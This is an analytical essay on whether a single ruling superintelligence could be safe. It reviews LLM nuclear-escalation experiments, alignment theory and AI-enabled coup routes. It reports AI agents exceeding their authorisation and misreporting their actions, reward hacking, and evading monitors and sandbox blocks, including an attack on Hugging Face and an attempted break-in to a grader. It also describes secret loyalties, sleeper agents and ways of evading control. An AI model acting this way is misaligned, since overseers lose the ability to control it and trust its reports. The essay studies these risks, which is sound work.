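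*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Nine models advised a country called Alpha, the only one with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a contest with its rival, Beta. The prompt told the model that Alpha's leaders expected it to win, and that a nuclear launch would eliminate Beta with no possibility of retaliation. It didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied how well Alpha was already doing and ran each case 30 times. These are the launch rates for prompts in English.

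| Model | Alpha losing badly | Neither side ahead | Alpha sure to win anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

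Of these experiments, Touchent's comes closest to the situation of a single ruling AI, because Alpha has overwhelming power and nothing to fear. It also illustrates the difference between obedience and good values. An AI that cared only about its leaders' wish to win would launch every time, since launching guaranteed victory. To hold back, a model had to consider something the prompt left out. In the English runs where Alpha was sure to win anyway, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 in which it used moral language and 11 of the 17 in which it did not.

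That restraint was fragile. When Alpha was winning, telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. When the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Prompts written wholly in Japanese, without any such instruction, cut Sonnet's rate to zero and Gemini Pro's from 53 to 13 per cent, but made little difference to the models that launched almost every time. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Whatever the cause, an AI ruler's decision to destroy a country should not depend on the language it reasons in.

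Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore come from models that had reason to treat the scenario as a game. Refusing might be the right response to a real order, but the design left the models little opportunity to refuse.

### One model, very different results

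Models rarely choose nuclear strikes when nobody tells them to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In about half of the scenarios, the model had to advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to escalate a crisis. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, but recommended threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent.

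GPT-5.2 took part in this study as well as in Payne's and Touchent's, which allows a rough comparison.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Single questions about a crisis, with no instruction to win (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
| Crisis game with no deadline (Payne) | 17% of appearances |
| Crisis game with a deadline (Payne) | 100% of appearances |
| Board game against a defenceless rival, in English (Touchent) | 100% of runs |

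The rows measure different things, and Payne's count may include threats. Even so, the results vary too widely for any single figure to describe how willing this model is to use nuclear weapons. Anyone who approved it for a position of power based on one of these tests could be badly wrong about how it would act elsewhere.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. But a consistent model is not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent in these scenarios, and it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, and to recommend no escalation at all, at 58 per cent.

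The models also gave different advice to different countries. In otherwise identical situations, they recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited those doctrines. Adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models.

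Their results on disarmament are mixed. Nearly every answer advised states without nuclear weapons not to build them, but Gemini and GLM, a Chinese model, rejected arms-control agreements about 70 per cent of the time. The questions allowed only a yes or a no, which probably exaggerated the models' opposition to such agreements. In a small follow-up that also allowed "None of the above", 14 of 24 answers took that option, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

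Most of this work has AI act for separate states, so it is at least as relevant to human-led governance with AI advisers as to a single ruling AI. Payne told Axios that chatbots already help shape human strategists' discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). A single AI would have no equal rival to out-escalate in a nuclear crisis, but it would still have to decide how much force to use against people who resisted it. Only Touchent's experiment comes close to testing that decision.

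### Earlier studies and human players

This research began with much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models as the leaders of invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models responded to one another over a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 options that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, though peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. The study had no human group for comparison.

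*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning ability did not prevent this. If that result holds for stronger systems, it undermines the hope that a powerful AI would at least obey its owners. By 2026, the models in Payne's games could also deceive opponents and exploit their own reputations, but this did not make them reliably restrained.

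In the best-known comparison with human experts, *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts and had language models simulate the teams' decisions. The game had no nuclear options. The models' decisions broadly matched the experts', but the models could be more aggressive and responded strongly to changes in the scenario. Payne adds that the models took little account of differences between opponents. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful as an example of how to make such a comparison than as evidence of how today's systems would act.

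*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares newer models with human participants over two rounds of geopolitical decisions. Both the people and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Some models escalated more sharply than others, and the people fell in the middle. In political decisions, most models favoured diplomacy and coordination, as the people did. In economic decisions, Claude, Mistral and Qwen relied more on sanctions. These results don't support the claim that AI is generally more warlike than people.

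Nobody has yet given human experts the scenarios that Payne, Touchent or Jensen and colleagues used. Without that comparison, a high rate of nuclear use could mean that the models have poor judgement, or that the game would push anyone towards escalation. Human players can escalate too. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The outcome shocked participants, who helped to turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. League and Dawson note that wargames in general give players a strong bias towards action.

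Other simulations have had less dramatic results than Payne's. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining. Its author reached similar conclusions through tabletop exercises. This is some evidence that models can reproduce human judgements about escalation, but not that they improve on them.

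The human record in real crises is better than the record in games. Officers and leaders held back in 1962 and 1983, when they and their families could have died. No experiment can give an AI or a human player such stakes, so it would be unfair to conclude from an AI's behaviour in a game that it is more reckless than Kennedy was in office. It would be just as unfair to assume that a far more capable system would be wiser, since today's models are not superintelligent and are not known to be aligned in the sense that the case for a single AI requires.

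### Predicting well and choosing well

AI has a stronger record in forecasting, which is one part of good judgement. In the summer of 2025, a system built by Mantic, a British company, finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest to predict world events with hundreds of entrants. That autumn, superforecasters still beat every language model tested on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI had by then reached the level of strong human forecasters, but not the very best. Like the record of human forecasters, this record comes mostly from questions about the next few months.

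Of the three models in Payne's games, Claude predicted its opponents' moves most accurately and also crossed the tactical nuclear threshold most often. Its forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn.

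A forecast gives the likely results of an action, but not how much each result matters. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a threat has a 90 per cent chance of making a rival back down and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If it values success at 100 and counts war as a loss of 500, the threat is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so it makes the threat. If it counts war as a loss of 5,000, the same threat is worth −410, so it holds back. Better forecasting would not remove this difference, because the probabilities are already correct in both cases.

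Forecasts can also fail when an opponent changes its behaviour. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it in a nuclear attack. A superintelligence might avoid such mistakes, but a government could use its forecasts without giving it command of any weapons.

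## What aligned has to mean, and how far one fault would spread

Touchent's models launched nuclear strikes at very different rates depending on how they interpreted their goal. A ruling superintelligence's decisions would also depend on how it interpreted its goal, so the claim that an aligned one would be safer means little until someone specifies what it is aligned with. It could follow its owners' orders, act on good values of its own, or do what humanity would want after learning more and thinking longer. These goals can lead to opposite decisions in the same crisis.

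### One order, different answers

Suppose a ruler commands a superintelligence that no rival can overrule, and a rebel region has secretly built a few nuclear weapons. The ruler orders a nuclear first strike to destroy the weapons. The AI estimates that the strike would kill 2 million people, and that waiting carries a 50 per cent chance of a war that kills 10 million. The expected death toll from waiting is therefore 5 million, which is 3 million more than from the strike. This example assumes that the AI can find no gentler way to disarm the rebels, though a real superintelligence might.

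| Type of AI | Strike ordered, and it would save lives | Strike ordered, but it would cost lives | No order, but a strike would save lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Strikes | Strikes | Waits |
| Value-aligned, minimises deaths | Strikes | Refuses | Strikes |
| Value-aligned, never kills innocent people | Refuses | Refuses | Waits |
| Follows humanity's idealised wishes | Strikes only if those wishes strongly agree | Almost certainly refuses | Same as with an order |

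The obedient AI strikes because the ruler told it to, regardless of how many deaths it expects. It might warn the ruler first, but that is a weak safeguard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a genie that explains why a man's wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway. He sees little moral difference between giving the man this genie and shooting him.

The two value-aligned AIs disagree, even though many people would call both sets of values good. The one that minimises deaths would strike without an order, or even if ordered not to, so the decision would depend on its own estimate of the chance of war. The strike saves lives only if that chance is above 20 per cent. If the true chance were 10 per cent, the strike would on average kill a million more people than it saved.

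Even an AI that everyone agreed was aligned could also raise the risk of catastrophe while saving lives, depending on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. If the threshold is 100,000 deaths, striking makes a catastrophe certain, while waiting carries a 50 per cent chance of one. If the threshold is 10 million, striking cuts the chance from 50 per cent to zero.

### What humanity would want on reflection

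Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) so that neither a ruler nor a team of programmers would have to choose the AI's values. He defines it as the wishes we would all share "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond, his volition is still to get the box with the diamond.

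In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a calmer Fred would be horrified. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. A ruler's order to strike might also not count as the ruler's volition if it came from fear or revenge, but a ruler who wanted to save lives might still endorse the strike on reflection.

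CEV would also weigh the wishes of everyone else, including the rebels. Yudkowsky suggests that it should require much wider agreement to bring about a particular outcome than to prevent one. This counts against the strike, because the people living near the weapons would strongly object. But they would also object to the war that might follow if the AI waited, so the rule doesn't settle the case. Later in the essay, he treats these rules as optional, since they might make a flawed first design too hard to replace.

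If humanity's wishes are too inconsistent or unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. That is sensible while people are still building the system, but if the AI is already the only thing preventing a nuclear war, shutting down could let the war happen.

CEV's main attraction is that it allows for its makers' mistakes. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says the builders should not directly impress their personal values on the AI. He also rejects short lists of moral rules, because an AI that followed one would disregard everything the list left out. For example, it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. CEV would instead include the moral progress people can be expected to make, and CEV itself could be replaced with something better if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored that.

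Critics doubt that the wishes of very different people would converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will turn out. People might agree more easily about catastrophes, since almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a nuclear war, but they can still disagree about how many lives to risk now to prevent a larger war later.

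CEV would also be very hard to check. Yudkowsky accepts that some extrapolated wishes would be incomprehensible to the people who supposedly hold them. He wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to follow someone's volition while that person protested, though he thinks different precautions apply to an AI. He also conceded that the technical problem might be impossible or ill-defined.

### Four conditions for a safe ruler

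An aligned AI must first have the right aims. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. More intelligence would not correct the mistake, because a highly intelligent system can pursue a worthless goal as skilfully as a good one.

The aims must also stay stable while the AI rewrites its own code. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought this relatively straightforward in theory, but stability would preserve bad aims as well as good ones. An AI has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then do less to achieve the original one. Designers would therefore need aims that resist accidental change but still allow correction. Even a small yearly chance of harmful drift would matter if the AI ruled permanently. If that chance were 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent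 over 1,000 years.

Good aims are not enough if the AI misjudges unfamiliar situations. A ruling AI would keep facing such situations, because its own decisions would change the world it had learned about.

Finally, people need a way to verify all this before they hand over power, since they could not take it back afterwards. Testing alone gives limited assurance. If an AI passes all 1,000 tests it is given, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). At that rate, it would make about 30 mistakes in 10,000 comparable decisions. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real situations and that the AI doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

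If right aims, stability and competence each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be about 73 per cent, leaving a 27 per cent chance of failure. If every failure were catastrophic, that would be well above the limit of about 18 per cent in the earlier invented example. Verification would let people refuse to put an unsafe AI in charge, though it would not improve the AI itself.

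### Why one system changes the effect of an error

Several fallible checks can be much safer than any one of them. Suppose three bodies review every major action, and each misses 10 per cent of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 per cent of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Real checks often share weaknesses. A single fault that disables several safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure. In 2011, for example, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. If a shared fault disables all three reviewers 5 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the chance that a bad act gets through is

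0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1 per cent, some 50 times as high as before. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same weakness would barely help, because the total would still be 5.01 per cent. Halving the common-cause failure would cut it to 2.6 per cent.

A single AI with no independent check would have to miss fewer than 5.1 per cent of its own bad acts to do better than the three reviewers who share a weakness, and fewer than 0.1 per cent to do better than three independent reviewers. Human governments probably lie between these cases, because they have different laws, leaders and intelligence services but can still make the same mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several governments wrongly believed that the country had chemical and biological weapons.

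An error also spreads further under a singleton, where, as Bostrom puts it, "all the eggs are in one basket". One flaw in a ruling AI could affect every region and every similar decision at once.

By contrast, when any single actor can start a disaster, each extra actor adds to the risk, as in the earlier example of nine nuclear states. It is therefore safer to have few actors who can start a disaster and many who can stop one. A single ruling AI would remove people's power to start disasters, but also their power to stop the AI.

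Nielsen argues that aligning individual AI systems does little about dangers that anyone can trigger. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents. A ruling AI could stop everyone else from building or altering their own AI systems, but that protection would come from its monopoly as much as from its good aims.

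### Whether a single AI could check itself

The ruling AI could run many copies of itself and let them vote. But if the copies share a flaw, a million of them are no safer than one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two related risks for groups of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.

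One such group failure happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents running a single internal prototype, IM1, carried out most of the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so using two models from the same company did not prevent the attack. Agents ordered to police the others might have acted differently.

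Designers could instead train rival modules on different data, by different methods, and reward them for exposing one another's mistakes. If this cut the common-cause failure in the earlier example from 5 to 1 per cent, only 1.1 per cent of bad acts would get through. But the modules would still share hardware and designers, and a central AI that could rewrite them could end their independence.

Tests that share a tool have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has considered whether a model doing research could alter the code or results of safety evaluations, or mislead researchers about its experiments. One corrupted program could defeat every check that relied on it.

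Models from different companies differ in their faults. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public comparison in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content it processed.

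Models with different failure rates may still fail on the same cases, so different rates don't show that their failures are independent. If the failures of Fable and Gemini Flash were independent, both would fail on 2.6 per cent of tasks. If Gemini Flash failed on every task that Fable did, both would fail on 4.1 per cent, and Gemini Flash would add nothing as a check on Fable. Anyone relying on different models to check each other would therefore need to measure how often they fail on the same tasks.

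Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might increase its own internal diversity, for instance by using evolutionary algorithms, if this served its goals. The AI would then decide how much criticism it faced. A stronger arrangement would give separate modules the power to block the centre's decisions. Such a system could still be a singleton, since Bostrom's definition allows for internal division, but its safety would depend on divided power as well as alignment. Like any system of vetoes, it would also sometimes block good acts, and delay can be dangerous in an emergency.

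### What 2026 showed about current alignment

Developers already struggle to keep their agents within the limits they set. In one case, agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the attack ended on 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the agents also tried to break into the system that graded them, according to IBTimes UK.

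The UK's AI Security Institute later found that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in tests, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. One agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new reporting scheme, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI disclosed four more in October and rated two of those critical, but it did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

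California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claim, and OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this behaviour was caused by safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

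Human overseers sometimes intervened in time by halting training, which nobody could do to an AI that no one can overrule. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and held back larger runs for longer while it tightened security, according to its *Path to Astra*.

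OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model exceeded its authorisation and did not always disclose its actions accurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Mint adds that it was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. This suggests that training an agent to persist can make it harder to keep within limits. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause and retrain the same base model by rewarding correct behaviour. Such training might correct the fault or teach the model to behave well only when it expects someone to check.

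Evaluators can also reach conflicting results. OpenAI called the earlier GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in the AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

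These findings can both be true. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have known that the attacks were simulated. A more capable model will also complete more of the attacks it attempts, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the model was more willing to attack. Still, OpenAI's results alone would have given too favourable a picture.

Verification seems to be getting harder. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of the published tests. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs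 of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its 0.8 per cent rate of reward hacking is encouraging but, for these reasons, hard to interpret.

Developers nonetheless rate the present danger as small. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges the expected harm from known misalignment to be low, and considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. In November it again rated misalignment risk as low, this time for its newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating but disputes Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross a separate threshold for autonomy.

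Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" judgement on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends partly on how independent they are of one another. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one line of evidence at once.

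The ratings would not carry over to a ruling superintelligence. Anthropic's argument relies partly on its models' limited ability to act covertly and on safeguards that would probably catch or contain harmful behaviour. A superintelligence would probably be very good at acting covertly, and one that nobody could overrule would face no outside safeguards.

### Why stipulating alignment answers only one question

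Supporters of a single aligned superintelligence can reply that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not aligned, so their behavior is weak evidence of how an aligned system would govern. This is a fair reply to the stipulated question, in which the chance of alignment failure, *q*, is zero.

Even then, the reply works fully only if we assume the AI is competent and stable as well as well-intentioned. An AI with excellent values could still destroy the rebel region because it overestimated the chance of war, and no independent authority could correct it.

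The reply does not settle whether anyone should try to build such a system, because that depends on *q*. Present faults are some, but not strong, evidence about *q*, because future developers may use different methods and some of today's models reward-hack much less than others. It is more worrying that alignment is hard to verify, because a model that recognises tests and hides its reasoning can appear aligned whether or not it is. If that trend continues, people may have to decide whether to hand over power without a reliable estimate of *q*.

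## Who would command the AI, and whether they could be removed

A superintelligence that obeyed perfectly would be only as safe as the people who gave it orders. Nobody could resist those people by force, and they would no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers who have sometimes stopped rulers by refusing to cooperate. An AI with good values of its own might refuse abusive orders, but it would then hold the final authority itself. In either case, people might never be able to remove a bad ruler. There is plenty of historical evidence about how tyrannies rise and fall, but claims about what AI would change rest on argument and a few experiments with today's models.

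### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Even a dictator depends on others to fire the guns, run the ministries and keep the factories open. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could free rulers from this dependence.

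Suppose an illegal order needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 1.2 per cent (0.8²⁰). It rises to 33 per cent if AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, and to 100 per cent if they replace all 20.

Real commanders watch one another, so the calculation overstates the protection they give. If a plotter convinces the army that he has already won, nearly everyone may obey him. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Stalin and Mao found enough willing people to kill on an enormous scale. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable safeguard, but a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not face it at all.

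He would also have less to fear once in power. Strikes work because strikers are hard to replace, and robots could weaken that leverage. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run, and that mass production could cut this to less than one dollar, though today's robots can't do most human jobs. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies instead of taxpayers would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as has happened in some oil-rich countries. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

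### Three routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group or a single person could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

One way a leader could seize power is with AI built to obey him openly. Suppose an army preparing for war replaces its soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. If nobody has specified which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order. A commander-in-chief has a legitimate claim to obedience, so demanding it needn't look like preparation for a coup. He wouldn't need the whole army either, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

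A company's chief executive could instead give AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve customers but acted for him on command. If AI systems already did the company's research, he could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until one controlled military equipment. Checks at the time of purchase might come too late, because the model would already be trying to pass them. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

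The third route is exclusive access. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly accelerated its own development, those months could be an enormous lead, and a few executives or officials might be the only people able to use the best systems. They could hack the army's robots, especially if the same AI had written the software for most of them, or secretly manufacture drones in automated factories. They could also take power gradually by using the AI to win elections, exploit legal loopholes and prosecute opponents.

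Each route makes the others easier. In one fictional scenario, a scientist who runs the only American AI project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, he makes all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the scientist surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. His motive resembles the main argument for a single ruling AI, that it could prevent a war human leaders might start.

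If one country had a large enough lead in AI, a coup there could give the plotters control of other countries too. But an AI that only pretended to serve the plotters could help them seize power and then take it for itself.

### Which safeguards would survive

Davidson and colleagues propose setting rules for how AI may behave, enforcing those rules with technical checks, and distributing power over AI more widely. The table applies their main proposals to a single ruling AI.

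| Safeguard | What it prevents | Under a single ruling AI |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and to refuse to plant secret loyalties | Openly abusive orders | Works only if the ruler can't retrain the AI |
| Let outside auditors examine models, code and training data | Secret loyalties | Auditors would have no equally capable AI to help them |
| Buy military AI from several independent developers | One developer controlling the whole army | Impossible |
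| Divide command of military AI among many officials, with a possible court veto | A coup ordered by one person | Works only if the AI respects the division |
| Give legislators and auditors access to the best AI | One group having far better strategy and advice than everyone else | They could consult the ruling AI, but not a rival to it |

Most of these safeguards are much weaker without a rival AI. Davidson and colleagues argue similarly against merging a country's AI developers into one project, because nobody outside the project would have the skill to check its systems, no competing AI could monitor them, and a secret loyalty or security flaw would affect every institution that used them. They accept that a merger could also slow the race between developers, free up money for safety research and make models harder to steal. They advise avoiding centralisation unless other risks require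 it, and then making the project answerable to courts, legislators and ideally allied governments.

"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" says that safeguards could reduce the risk of such coups to a very low level if work begins now, but nobody has tested this. The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that many potential plotters are opportunists, so removing easy opportunities would stop most attempts. It also argues that leaders all have reason to support limits on seizing power while they don't know who will be in a position to do it. A leader who knew he had won would no longer have that reason.

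### Obedience trades one danger for another

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a trade-off between two dangers of AI that is far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. Such an AI may take power to pursue its own goals if they differ from ours. But if it reliably does what its operators want, it may give them the power to dominate everyone else. Techniques that reduce the first danger can increase the second, because an AI is of little use to a dictator unless it follows orders.

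Some philosophers think this follows from the meaning of alignment, since a fully aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that it depends on whose goals the AI serves. The AI could serve one general and give no weight to anyone else's interests, or it could serve every being whose interests matter morally. But anyone who can retrain the AI can make it serve a smaller group.

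Current techniques make such retraining possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and constitutional AI uses another model's judgements instead. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. With representation engineering, developers can alter a model's internal activity to make it more or less honest, for example. A small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. The worst danger comes from a model's developers, or whoever controls them, because they can change its goals, while ordinary users can only try to trick it with prompts.

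The kind of alignment also matters. An AI whose goals match its master's today, but would not change with them, is poorly suited to plans that take years. An AI that adopts its master's goals as they change can carry out long and complicated plans, but its next master could use it just as easily.

Making an AI more likely to obey can still reduce the total risk of catastrophe, even though it raises the risk from masters who abuse it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disobedient AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an obedient one has a 10 per cent chance because its masters might abuse it. Raising the chance that the AI obeys from 50 to 90 per cent increases the risk from its masters from 5 to 9 per cent, but cuts the total risk from 45 to 17 per cent.

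Even if the AI obeyed perfectly, the 10 per cent risk from its rulers would remain, and new rulers would add to it. If ten rulers commanded the AI in turn, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65 per cent. Anyone who claims that an obedient superintelligence would reduce catastrophic risk therefore has to say who would command it and how they would choose their successors.

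Some measures might reduce both dangers at once. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, prevents a few people from monopolising it but lets more people misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's general argument is plausible, but they examine only a few current techniques and call their conclusion necessarily speculative.

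### An AI that refuses

An AI that resisted misuse might avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman AI with this goal would usually succeed, though someone might have planted a hidden weakness during training. They also doubt that developers would want such an AI, because customers prefer assistants that do what they are told. Many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. This protects people if the AI's values are wrong, but anyone who can correct an AI can also redirect it to new purposes.

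Suppose a ruler orders the AI to arrest opposition leaders, and it refuses. If the ruler can retrain it, the refusal only delays the arrests. If nobody can, the AI makes the final decision about what counts as abuse. A court could decide that instead, but the court would depend on the AI to enforce its judgment, and a ruler who appointed the judges could get the judgment he wanted.

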